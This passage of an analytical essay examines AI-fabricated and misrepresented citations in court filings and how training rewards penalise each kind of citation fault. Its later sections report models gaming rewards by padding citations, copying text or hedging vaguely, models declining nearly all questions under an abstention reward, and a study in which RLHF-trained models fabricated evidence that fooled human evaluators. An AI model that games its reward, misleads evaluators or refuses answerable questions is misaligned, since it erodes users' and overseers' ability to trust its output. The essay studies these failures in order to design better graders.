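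Sanctions also depend on factors other than the citation itself. The judge in *Mata* penalised the lawyers partly for defending the fake cases instead of promptly correcting the record. Courts may also expect more of a lawyer than of someone without legal training. Social Science Space found that about 28 per cent of the 719 incidents led to warnings and 19 per cent to fines, most of them under $5,000 in the United States, but did not break these figures down by type of fault.

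Trial courts miss some faults. For *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California case from the same two weeks, the database lists both a lawyer and a judge as AI users and records one fabricated case and one misrepresented legal rule. The appeal court reversed the judgment and sent the case back.

### Why the record favours fabrications

A fault enters the database only if someone notices it, a court mentions it and Charlotin finds the ruling. UNC Law Library notes that its own searches likewise find only the lawyers and litigants who were caught and whose conduct a court reported. Even counts of those cases differ. In early June 2026, Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put its warning on 889 and Westlaw on 797.

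Each step is more likely to catch invented cases than misrepresented ones. The opponent is likely to notice first, having more reason to check than a peer reviewer. If a case does not exist, the argument that rests on it may fail, and the side that cited it may lose its credibility. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* calls checking an opponent's citations both a strategic necessity and a professional obligation. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the lender's lawyer noticed that the borrower's opening brief cited six nonexistent cases. The appeal papers eventually contained 23 fake citations, as well as many misrepresentations of real ones.

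Judges have less time for such searches. A federal judge in Laredo, Texas, wrote that the court had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Litigants who lack a lawyer or enough time are also likely to check their opponents' citations less thoroughly.

It is much easier to prove that a case doesn't exist than that it was misrepresented. Anyone can search for a nonexistent case, and the person who cited it can rebut the charge only by producing a copy. A misrepresented case will turn up in that search. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that such a case passes a check in KeyCite, Westlaw's tool for looking up a case's status, and that a quick skim may even confirm that it concerns a related area of law. Charlotin also regards this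 kind as harder to spot, according to MPR News (2025). Even when the opponent reads the decision, the two sides may disagree about what it means. Lawyers routinely argue for generous readings of earlier cases, and a judge can reject a strained reading without accusing anybody of misconduct.

The database also requires a link to AI. It lists the AI tool only as "Implied" for 39 of the 50 rulings from May. A citation to a case that does not exist strongly suggests that a language model was involved, whereas a lawyer can misread a real case without any help. Rulings that involve only misrepresentation are therefore less likely to qualify, even when AI caused the error.

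The totals can be distorted when some kinds of citation failure are recorded more often than others. Suppose lawyers cite 100 nonexistent cases and misrepresent 300 real ones. If 60 per cent of the nonexistent cases reach the record but only 10 per cent of the misrepresented ones do, the record will contain 60 fabrications and 30 misrepresentations, so fabrication will look twice as common as misrepresentation when it was actually a third as common.

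The actual gap is smaller. Fabrications appear in 1.5 times as many of the May rulings as misrepresentations. If a filing with a fabrication is more than 1.5 times as likely to enter the database as one with a misrepresentation, then misrepresentation is more widespread. That seems quite possible because the two are discovered in such different ways, but nobody can calculate the true ratio from rulings alone. That would require a random audit of citations in court filings, including filings that no opponent had challenged, like the medical audits of published papers.

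Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classes 64 per cent of entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer and 18 per cent as involving lawyers. Lee warns that these shares describe the collection and do not show which group makes more errors. The tracker also includes suspected and disputed cases, so its totals are not directly comparable with Charlotin's.

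### Whether the problem is shrinking

Robert reports that the number of cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and does not think the overall number of cases is large.

Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more rulings. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database held only 719 in mid-December 2025, so Charlotin has probably added around 200 older cases since then. The counts for the latest quarters may grow in the same way, and the fourth was little more than half over when Robert's article appeared.

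Even a real decline would mainly be in the faults that courts notice. If models now invent fewer cases but still misreport real ones, opponents will find fewer obvious fakes, and judges will have fewer reasons to examine the other citations. The total could then fall faster than the number of faulty citations. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Fabricated material still appeared in 42 of the 50 rulings from May. That would be expected if invented cases remain the easiest to catch, whether or not the court is right about the trend.

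## How training rewards score each failure

Editors and courts usually find a faulty citation after someone has relied on it. Developers can act earlier, during training, when a grader scores every practice answer and the model learns to avoid whatever lowers its score. But this scoring doesn't discourage faults that the grader ignores, and it barely discourages those that lower the score only slightly.

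### From readers' preferences to automatic judges

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of these graders through three systems. Nakano and colleagues trained WebGPT (2022) on people's preferences between answers with citations. For GopherCite (2022), Menick and colleagues had a separate model judge whether each quoted passage supported its claim, and used the yes-or-no verdict as the reward. Asai and colleagues used a language model's judgements to train Self-RAG (2024) to mark, as it writes, whether a passage supports its sentence.

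Developers usually turn readers' votes into a reward by training a second model to predict which answer readers will prefer and using its prediction as the score. A reward learned from the votes on Search Arena could rise with irrelevant citations as well as supporting ones, and those votes would provide little basis for penalising a source that contradicts the claim. Votes by researchers would be a better guide for the reward.

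Voters on Search Arena may have liked the fuller answers rather than the irrelevant citations in them, but a reward model trained on their votes learns from the correlation either way. If the reward model can't distinguish a full answer from a padded one, the model being trained can raise its score by padding.

### The DR Tulu citation reward

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an open model that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long report. They took some training questions from Search Arena, but a language model did the grading. Most of the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. A separate reward covers citations.

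Every snippet of text that DR Tulu retrieves has an identifier, and the model cites a snippet by attaching its identifier to a claim. The first part of the citation reward, R, is the share of the distinct identifiers in the answer that resolve, meaning that they match a snippet the model retrieved. The second part is an average over claims. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, reads each claim with the snippets cited for it and gives two marks:

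- *Support*, s, is 1 if the snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't support it.
- *Relevance*, p, is 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are not.

If a claim has no citation, p is 1, and s is 0 or 1 depending on whether the judge thinks the claim needs one. The two marks combine in the same way as recall and precision in F1:

claim score = 2sp / (s + p), or 0 if both marks are 0

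citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × R

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with its own source. If all ten citations are sound, the reward is 1. The table shows the reward when one of them fails.

| Fault in one claim | R | Support | Relevance | Claim score | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent source | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Irrelevant source | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
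| Misreported source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Partial support | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Needed citation missing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

An invented source reduces the reward most because it lowers both parts, assuming the judge finds no support when there is no snippet to read. Partial support reduces the reward only a little because the relevance mark has no middle value. A source that backs half of a claim is still relevant, so p is 1 and the claim scores two-thirds of a point. If the reward used the support mark alone, partial support would reduce it by 0.03. If the judge mistakenly called the source irrelevant, the claim would score 0 and the reduction would triple from 0.02 to 0.06.

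One invented source therefore lowers the reward as much as five partly supported claims, and one irrelevant source as much as three. These ratios follow from the three-point support scale, the formula for the claim score, and the weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which Shao and colleagues describe simply as fixed. Any reward that adds such marks together determines how much each failure counts relative to the others, whether or not anyone chose those ratios.

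Misattribution has no row in the table because DR Tulu cites identifiers and doesn't have to write out authors and titles. It can still attach the wrong snippet to a claim, which lowers its reward by 0.06 if the snippet doesn't support the claim.

### Faults that cost little or nothing

An identifier resolves only if the model retrieved the snippet while answering the question. The model therefore loses as much reward for citing a real paper from memory as for inventing one. This is harsh when the model remembers the paper correctly, but it discourages citing from memory, which produces most invented references.

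The reward penalizes padding much less. The judge reads all the snippets for a claim together, so adding an irrelevant source to a well-supported claim should not lower the reward. Adding an invented source to such a claim lowers it by about 0.04, because one of 11 identifiers fails to resolve while the claim keeps its full score.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapted this reward for a model of the same size. It kept the 0.6 and 0.4 but changed the second part to depend also on how evenly the citations are spread through the answer and how many different sources there are, up to six. An answer with only three sources, all sound and well spread, loses 0.04, twice what it would lose if one claim in ten were only partly supported. Attaching three more retrieved snippets to claims that already have support would recover the 0.04, even if the snippets were irrelevant.

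Their instructions to the judge also reduce the penalty for the later grades. A claim counts as fully supported if the snippet backs "most information" in it, and as partly supported if the snippet backs more than half, even if a small portion contradicts the snippet. If a writer reports veltorin's effect correctly but drops "over 65", most of the information is still right, so the omission could carry no penalty. If the writer changes 24 per cent to 42, only a small portion of the claim contradicts the snippet, so the judge could call it partly supported, and the penalty would fall from 0.06 to 0.02.

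The instructions describe full support as a near-identical match between claim and snippet, which favours copying. During training, a language model compares DR Tulu's answers and adds criteria that penalise undesirable behaviour. Shao and colleagues give the example of copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision.

The citation reward makes up only a fifth of DeepRubric's total, which has a maximum of 1. In the ten-claim example, an invented source lowers the total by 0.02 and a partly supported claim lowers it by 0.004. Another part of the total adds 0.04 if the answer includes any citation. Training compares each answer with seven others to the same question, so a difference of 0.004 will have little influence unless the answers score almost equally on everything else.

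The rubric, which makes up half of the total, can catch some errors that the citation reward misses. Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports and changed three to five facts in each, such as names and dates. Their rubrics scored the original above the altered version in 93.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 86.8 per cent for rubrics written from the question and search results. But the rubrics average only seven criteria per question, so they can miss an error in a minor claim. They also specify what the report should state, so a true claim with an irrelevant source can earn full marks.

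### Rewards with other aims

A model that must always answer has an incentive to produce something, with citations, even when its search has failed. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, reward a search model for declining such questions. Their method, AWA-RL, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and an amount that varies by question for replying that there is not enough information. They first estimate p, the chance that an earlier version of the model answers the question correctly. Declining then earns:

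1 − p^γ

Here γ is a setting between 0 and 1, called "courage". At the preferred value of 0.2, the reward for declining is 0.37 if the model would be right one time in ten and 0.13 if it would be right half the time. The average reward for an attempt is p, the chance of being right, so declining gives a higher reward only if p is below about 25 per cent. A further adjustment changes the reward if the model declines too often or too rarely. Fixed rewards for declining worked less well. When the model had no earlier training on search examples, a fixed reward of just 0.05 led it to decline 99.9 per cent of questions.

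AWA-RL also scores citations for coverage and redundancy. Coverage measures how many of the facts needed for the answer appear in the cited passages. The redundancy penalty rises from 0 to 1 with the share of citations that are irrelevant or repeat what another citation shows. The final score weights coverage at 3, the outcome at 2 and redundancy at −1.

Unlike the DR Tulu reward, this one penalizes padding, but it would also count two independent trials with the same result as redundant, even though the second makes the claim more credible. The method also converts each component into standard deviations from the average of 16 answers to the same question, which can hide how bad a fault is. If only one of the 16 answers has redundant citations, it loses the same amount whether a few or most of its citations are redundant.

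*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model only for finding the paper that an author cited. The model reads a passage with the citation removed, searches a scholarly index and chooses a paper. It earns 1 if it chooses the author's source and 0 otherwise. It can choose only a paper it has retrieved, so it cannot invent one.

This reward gives an equally good alternative the same score as an irrelevant paper. It also rewards the model for repeating an author's error. A model trained this way on the opioid literature would have received the full reward for citing Porter and Jick's letter as evidence that addiction is rare. Choi and colleagues present recovering the original citation as a first step and leave it to a separate check to determine whether the cited paper supports the claim.

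In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write peer reviews and another to write authors' replies. A program checks every reference against the log of the model's searches. If any reference doesn't match the title and identifier of a retrieved paper, the answer receives a penalty of 1.0. InternReviewer's total reward was just under 4 by the end of training, so the penalty is about a quarter of that. Further invented references don't increase the penalty, whereas DR Tulu loses points for each one.

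Another part of their reward checks that the citation markers in the text match the reference list, and deducts points for duplicates and numbers out of order. No part of the reward checks whether a cited paper supports the claim.

The next table compares how these rewards treat each grade. The DR Tulu column gives the cost of one fault among ten claims.

| Failure | DR Tulu | AWA-RL | AttriCite | InternReviewer |
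|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nonexistent | 0.10 | Lost coverage | Impossible | 1.0 for the whole answer |
| 2. Misattributed | 0.06 if the wrong source lacks the claim | Lost coverage | No reward | 1.0 if the title or identifier is wrong |
| 3. Irrelevant | 0.06 | Redundancy penalty | No reward | Nothing |
| 4. Misreported | 0.06, or 0.02 if the judge sees partial support | Nothing, unless the final answer is wrong | Not tested | Nothing |
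| 5. Partial support | 0.02 | Lost coverage if a needed fact has no source | Not tested | Nothing |

### What the training runs achieved

| System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | Citation precision | 65.3 | 90.5 |
| DR Tulu | Citation recall | 51.6 | 71.6 |
| DeepRubric | Citation precision | 83.9 | 91.5 |
| DeepRubric | Citation recall | 61.4 | 72.2 |
| AWA-RL | Correct answers, as a share of attempts | 55.9% | 66.2% |
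| AWA-RL | Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| AttriCite | Author's source recovered | 49.4% | 59.8% |
| InternReviewer | Markers match the reference list (score) | −0.93 | 0.79 |
| InternReviewer | References match the search log (score) | −0.82 | 0.86 |

For DR Tulu and DeepRubric, citation precision is roughly the share of citations that support their claims, and recall is roughly the share of claims with adequate support. Their scores come from a benchmark of scientific questions. "Before" means after the model had learned from example answers but before reinforcement learning. For AWA-RL, "before" means the same training as "after" but without a reward for declining, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the citation scores.

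DR Tulu's improvement is large, but it is hard to tell how much the citation reward contributed. Shao and colleagues switched the reward off after 650 of 4,000 training steps because it had levelled off and its many calls to the judge slowed training. To test this choice, they continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 both ways. The overall score on the scientific questions was 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it. Both versions had already trained on the reward for 650 steps, so the test shows only that another 650 brought no visible gain.

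Later results suggest that citations get worse without a reward. Shao and colleagues turned the citation reward back on at step 3,350 because the citations had become worse. Zhu and colleagues' scores for two earlier versions of DR Tulu show the start of the decline. Precision fell from 90.6 at step 1,000 to 88.6 at step 1,900, and recall fell from 76.1 to 73.7. By the end of training, precision had recovered to 90.5, but recall had fallen further to 71.6.

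Choi and colleagues got their gain of about ten points from only 350 training passages. Gemma 4 31B, a much larger model without this training, recovered 72.0 per cent of the sources in the same test.

InternReviewer learned the easy parts of its reward quickly during training. The format score, which covers section headings and length, was already 1.492 out of 1.5 before training and reached 1.499 after the first step. The score for matching markers rose from −0.93 to 0.82 in the first 100 steps, then levelled off slightly below that. The score for references that match the search log rose slowly over almost all of the roughly 800 steps.

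Once every answer earns full marks for format, that score no longer separates good answers from bad ones. Su and colleagues keep it so that the model continues to follow the format. The first part of DR Tulu's citation reward could also stop separating good answers from bad ones. When all the identifiers resolve, R is always 1, and only the judge's marks for support and relevance can still improve the citations.

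If a review with no unmatched references earns +1, which would fit the results, the log scores imply that the share of such reviews rose from about 9 to 93 per cent. But the untrained model's failures include real papers cited from memory as well as invented ones, so the rise may not be due only to fewer inventions.

A small comparison gives another reason to be wary of rewards based on preference. Annotators preferred GPT-5.2's reviews to human ones in 90 per cent of comparisons, although the model scored −0.46 for matching references to the log. They preferred InternReviewer's reviews to human ones in 85 per cent. All the published win rates are multiples of 5 per cent, so there may have been only about 20 comparisons per model, too few to separate the two.

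### How reliable a cheap judge is

A judge has to be cheap because it scores so many answers. DR Tulu wrote 256 practice answers per step, about a million over the whole run. Leung and colleagues tested eight possible judges, whose costs differed by a factor of 49, on 624 citations in a report covering 25 topics. The researchers had altered about 60 per cent of the claims, for example by changing a date or reversing cause and effect. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether each source was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

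F1 in this test measures how well a judge recognises sound citations. On relevance, F1 scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.91, and GPT-5-mini, the third-cheapest judge, scored highest. On support, they ranged from 0.65 for the cheapest judge to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive, but the margins of error overlapped.

Six language models produced the reference labels, and a person reviewed them all and settled 378 disagreements. The two winners, GPT-5-mini and Opus, were among the six. On the disputed cases, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but Opus's F1 on support fell to 0.67, behind GPT-5.4-mini at 0.78. Opus may therefore have led on support partly because it helped write the labels.

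The judges rejected at least 86 per cent of the altered claims on average, even when the changes were as subtle as mixing true and false details. They may have done so well partly because they tend to reject claims in general. Only 18.4 per cent of all the citations counted as supported, so fewer than half of even the unaltered claims could have passed. The judges wrongly rejected between 18 and 47 per cent of the roughly 115 supported citations.

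Errors of this size would matter in the ten-claim example. If all ten citations were sound and the judge rejected 18 to 47 per cent of them, the answer would lose 0.11 to 0.28 on average, more than the penalty for an invented source. Some of that noise averages out over many answers, but the errors also change the relative penalties. Suppose a judge rejects 47 per cent of sound citations and all unsound ones. Replacing a sound source with an irrelevant one then lowers the score by only 0.03 on average, because the judge might have rejected the sound one anyway. Replacing it with an invented one lowers the score by 0.07, because a simple lookup still catches the invented identifier. The penalty for invention would be more than twice the penalty for irrelevance, compared with 1.7 times under a perfect judge.

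An imperfect judge can still be good enough for training. Shao and colleagues tried replacing their GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the small model from which they trained DR Tulu, to judge answers and write the rubrics. After 1,000 steps, the average score on four benchmarks was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. But these are overall scores, and the trained model could reach them even if the judge missed most cases of partial support.

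### Results by grade

None of these five training papers breaks down its main results by grade of failure before and after training. Su and colleagues come closest. They score the match with the search log separately from the match between markers and references, but both scores concern the reference list. Citation precision and recall each combine several grades of failure, so DR Tulu's precision could have risen from 65.3 to 90.5 because the model stopped citing irrelevant pages, even if it still dropped limits such as "over 65" as often as before.

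Developers could get a rough count of failures at each grade from marks that the DR Tulu grader already produces. An identifier that doesn't resolve suggests grade 1, an irrelevant source grade 3, a relevant source with no support grade 4, and partial support grade 5. Developers could compare the counts from the start and end of training without labelling anything new, although the counts would include the grader's mistakes.

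## How heavily training should penalise each failure

Developers designing a training reward have to decide which citation failure to penalise most heavily. One can reasonably argue for penalising invented sources most, or subtle misrepresentation, or whichever citation departs furthest from its source. The right penalty also depends on how often the grader misses a fault or flags a sound citation.

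### The case against invented sources

Ansari rejects the view that a bad reference is harmless if the research is sound, because a citation has three functions: it shows that earlier work exists and says what the writer claims, it lets readers trace a finding back to its data and methods, and it credits the people responsible. An invented source fails at all three, whereas readers can still find a paper whose author is misspelled "Smtih" if the rest of the reference is right. Invented sources can also be expensive. Deloitte Australia refunded A$98,000 after readers discovered fabricated citations in a report it had written for the government.

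A misreported source does less damage of this kind than an invented one, because the reader has a real source to check. If a writer cites the real veltorin trial for a 42 per cent cut in admissions, a reader who looks up the trial will find the true figure of 24 per cent.

But few readers open sources, so most will believe the 42 per cent anyway. Misreporting also defeats part of the first function, because the source does not contain the claim the writer attributes to it. Ansari also acknowledges that the tool that supplied the study's references would not detect subtle misrepresentation of real sources. The argument shows that invention is worse than a typing error, but not that it is worse than misrepresentation.

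### The case against subtle misrepresentation

He and colleagues point out that misrepresentation is often harder to detect than invention, because the claim is plausible and the reference is real. Undetected errors can persist and spread, as the misuse of Porter and Jick's letter did. Training could account for this by basing each penalty on the fault's expected harm, which is the harm it does if the reader believes it multiplied by the chance that the reader misses it.

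The figures here are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose a sound citation is worth 1 point to a reader and believing a faulty one does 10 points of harm, whatever the fault. A reader who checks a citation always catches an invented source, but catches a misreported figure only half the time and a missing limit, such as that a finding applies only to people over 65, only a quarter of the time. A casual reader checks one citation in ten, and a careful reader, such as an opposing lawyer, checks them all.

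| Failure | Casual reader misses | Expected harm | Careful reader misses | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent source | 90% | 9.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Misreported source | 95% | 9.5 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Partial support | 97.5% | 9.75 | 75% | 7.5 |

For the casual reader, the three failures are almost equally harmful, because someone who rarely checks misses inventions too. The argument from detection is therefore weak for the general public. It is much stronger for careful readers, and for publications where software removes invented references before anyone reads them. (The zero in the table ignores the time that a careful reader wastes searching for a work that doesn't exist.)

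The result depends heavily on the assumption that all three failures do equal harm. If a typical case of partial support did 1 point of harm instead of 10, its expected harm to a casual reader would be about 1, far below that of an invented source. No research on citation errors measures how much each grade of failure harms readers, so nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

Harm probably varies more within a grade than between grades. Omitting "over 65" could matter a great deal in advice to doctors and hardly at all in a history of the drug industry. For journals with limited budgets, He and colleagues suggest first checking the citations behind central conclusions, quantitative findings, methodological decisions and claims with serious consequences. A training reward could similarly weight each fault by the importance of the claim.

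### Ranking faults by distance from the source

The third approach is to penalise a citation according to how far the claim departs from its source, much as medical auditors separate major from minor errors. This is practical because a grader can compare a claim with its source without predicting what readers will do with the claim. It also favours small faults over large ones, and economists make a similar argument for punishing kidnapping less severely than murder. If omitting "over 65" were penalised as heavily as reversing the trial's result, a model that could not fully support its claim would not reduce its penalty by getting closer to the truth.

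Translation evaluation already uses such weights. In a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), evaluators mark each error in a translation and rate its severity. The default penalties come from *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024).

| Severity | Meaning | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault | 0 |
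| Minor | Limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is | 1 |
| Major | Serious effect on any of these | 5 |
| Critical | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm | 25 |

Evaluators can also multiply each penalty by a weight for the type of error, so that a legal translation loses more points for inaccuracy than for poor style. They then divide the total by the number of words. A client might accept 5 penalty points per 1,000 words in a legal text but 28 in technical help that users write for each other.

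MQM severity depends on an error's effect, not on how far it departs from the original. One wrong digit in a drug dose barely changes the text but could be a critical error. MQM is therefore a better precedent for weighting citation faults by harm than by distance.

The sizes of the penalties have little to do with measured harm. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a Google study of machine translation, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) fixed the penalty for a minor error at 1 and tried values from 1 to 10 for a major one. They chose 5 because it best balanced keeping the ranking of translation systems stable and telling the systems apart. They dropped the "critical" category because its meaning depends on context and they expected it to be highly subjective.

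Freitag and colleagues set the penalty for minor punctuation errors at only 0.1, partly because software can easily correct them. A punctuation error that changes the meaning, such as leaving out the comma in "Let's eat, grandma", still carries a penalty of 5. A citation reward could likewise give a small penalty for a wrong page number and a full one for an identifier that leads to a different paper.

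Long texts need different treatment from short ones. A large buyer of translations told Lommel and colleagues that one major mistranslation might be enough to fail a one-page sample, but that a seven-page sample should fail after three or four, rather than the seven that a per-page rule would require. Rewards that average over claims have the same weakness as the per-page rule, because a misreported source lowers the reward only a tenth as much in an answer with 100 claims as in one with ten. Many users of MQM fail a whole text for a single critical error.

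Lommel and colleagues also warn that trained linguists often disagree about the errors in a single sentence and how severe they are, but agree better on larger samples. The severity score for one citation is likely to be similarly unreliable. Random disagreement would mostly average out over a training run, but a consistent bias, such as treating irrelevant sources as partial support, would not.

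### Raising the penalty when the grader misses faults

In the economic theory of crime that Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, set out, a potential offender weighs the gain from a crime against the punishment and the chance of getting caught. If the authorities catch only half of all offenders, a fine has to be twice the harm to deter as strongly as certain punishment would. By the same logic, if a grader catches a fraction *d* of faults, the developer has to divide the penalty by *d*:

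penalty = expected harm / *d*

Suppose a simple lookup catches every invented source, and a judge catches 80 per cent of misreported sources and 40 per cent of cases of partial support. With the casual reader's figures, the penalties would be 9.0 for an invented source, 11.9 for a misreported source and 24.4 for partial support. Partial support would now carry the largest penalty, mainly because the judge misses most cases of it.

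This works only if the grader misses faults at random. Suppose half of the partially supported claims omit a population limit, which the grader catches 70 per cent of the time, and half overstate the strength of a finding, which it catches 10 per cent of the time. The average is still 40 per cent, but the expected penalty for an overstatement is only a quarter of the harm it does, so the model may learn to state population limits while continuing to overstate findings. The grader's catch rate on the remaining faults would then be 10 per cent, and the original penalty would be far too low. To detect this, the developer must check a fresh sample by hand during training and measure the catch rate for each type of fault.

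### How false flags limit the penalty

Heavy penalties also fall on sound citations that the grader wrongly flags. Suppose that 10 citations in 100 claim more than their sources support, and that the grader catches 40 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 90. It would make 4 correct flags and 4.5 false ones. At 24.4 points per flag, the penalties would total about 98 points for faulty citations and about 110 for sound ones.

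The reward still favours accuracy, because a faulty citation is eight times as likely as a sound one to draw a flag. The problem is that every citation becomes risky. Suppose that a citation earns 1 point if the grader accepts it and loses P points if the grader flags it, and that leaving it out scores 0. The average scores are:

sound citation: 0.95 − 0.05P

citation with partial support: 0.60 − 0.40P

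The penalty P has to be between 1.5 and 19 points. Below 1.5, a model would do better to include the faulty citation, and above 19, it would do better to leave out the sound one. The 24.4 points from the previous calculation is therefore too high, and a model facing that penalty would do best to cite nothing.

In general, if the grader wrongly flags a fraction *f* of sound citations, the penalty must be between (1 − *d*)/*d* and (1 − *f*)/*f*. The cheap judges that Leung and colleagues tested rejected between 18 and 47 per cent of sound citations, so the upper limit would be between about 4.6 and 1.1 points. Checking citations against the model's own search log produces almost no false flags, so the penalty could be very heavy, but this check catches only invented sources and those the model never retrieved.

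A developer could discourage the model from omitting citations by deducting a point for each missing one. In the example, this would raise the two limits from 1.5 to 4 and from 19 to 39. But the model could still avoid the risk by omitting the claim as well.

Developers could also pay for a better grader. Rasmusen (1995) models a similar choice for courts, taking into account the harm from crime, the expense of careful trials and the harm of convicting innocent people. In that model, the best policy is sometimes to raise both the penalty and the court's care abruptly once the harm from a crime passes a certain point. A developer could likewise use a cheap grader and a mild penalty for most claims, and an expensive grader and a heavy penalty for the most consequential ones.

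The full process that He et al. tested costs just over one cent per citation. For a training run with a million practice answers and ten citations in each, it would cost about $122,000, or about $12,000 if it covered only the most important tenth of the citations. The cost could be lower, because the grader often already has the relevant passage during training.

### Fewer answers and vaguer claims

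Penalties change how sure a model must be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests reward guessing because they give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of right-or-wrong scoring. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a fraction *t* confident, and deducting this much for a wrong answer:

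*t* / (1 − *t*)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent and 9 points for 90 per cent. (For 75 per cent the paper gives 2, but the formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 9, a model that has a 90 per cent chance of being right gains an average of 0.9 points from correct answers and loses an average of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 from wrong ones, so it breaks even. For citations, this penalty would encourage a model to cite a source only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that the source supported the claim.

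Kalai and colleagues say that penalties should ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the use and the user. Their scheme treats all errors alike, so it can be used to set how cautious a model should be, but not to decide whether an invented source should be penalised more heavily than a misreported one.

A later experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some idea of what such penalties do in training. They trained search models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount, *r*, for declining to answer. This gives the model the same incentives as a penalty of *r*/(1 − *r*) for errors, so the results can be read as a test of the formula, although the model was not told a confidence threshold. The table shows the results for a model that had first learned from example searches.

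| Reward for declining | Equivalent penalty | Questions declined | Correct, of those attempted | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.2% | 55.9% | 55.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 23.9% | 64.9% | 48.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 33.8% | 70.8% | 46.9% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 42.1% | 75.0% | 43.8% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 44.1% | 74.7% | 42.6% |

The highest reward for declining removed about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 13 correct ones. If the model's estimates of its own chances had been perfect, it would have attempted only questions it had more than an 80 per cent chance of getting right, but only 74.7 per cent of its attempts were correct. The fixed reward of 0.05 that made an untrained model decline almost everything is equivalent to a penalty of only about 0.05 points for a wrong answer. The formula describes what a model should do if it can estimate its own reliability accurately,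 which a model early in training may not be able to do.

Training may also make models more cautious in some subjects than in others. Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding models for declining to answer could make them refuse more questions about minority cultures and other subjects they know less well. A harsh citation penalty could similarly discourage models from citing work in fields where the grader wrongly flags more citations.

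Models can also avoid penalties by becoming vague. The claim "Veltorin may benefit some patients", with a citation to the trial, would pass every check, but it gives a doctor much less information than the 24 per cent figure. A reward for support therefore needs another component, such as DR Tulu's rubric, that gives credit for specific, useful information.

Hedging is useful only if models hedge mainly when they are likely to be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3 per cent of models' wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40.2 per cent, so a hedge was only a weak sign of error. If training rewarded hedges wherever they appeared, models would probably add them to correct answers too, making hedges an even weaker sign of error.

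### Errors that become harder to see

Training can also make faults more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on rewards that imitated human judgements. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Human evaluators with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

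The training barely improved the model's accuracy but made evaluators more likely to accept wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with a reward designed for the task, and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with a reward based on general preference votes. The models fabricated evidence before and after training, but evaluators found the later fabrications more persuasive. In one case, the model supported an answer about open-access publishing with invented statistics, and an evaluator gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

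Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with this experiment. The reward model received the question, the possible answers and the argument, but never the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question.

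They repeated the training with preference votes, using a newer model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text accounts for most of the gain. They tested only one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They accept the general concern and note that training on user feedback has already led commercial systems to mislead people.

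The correction is more useful for citation rewards than the original result. A grader that judges a claim without its source, like the reward model that was not given the passage, can reward only what looks like good support. A heavier penalty would then strengthen the incentive to look convincing. Developers should therefore give the grader the source text before they increase any penalty for misreporting.

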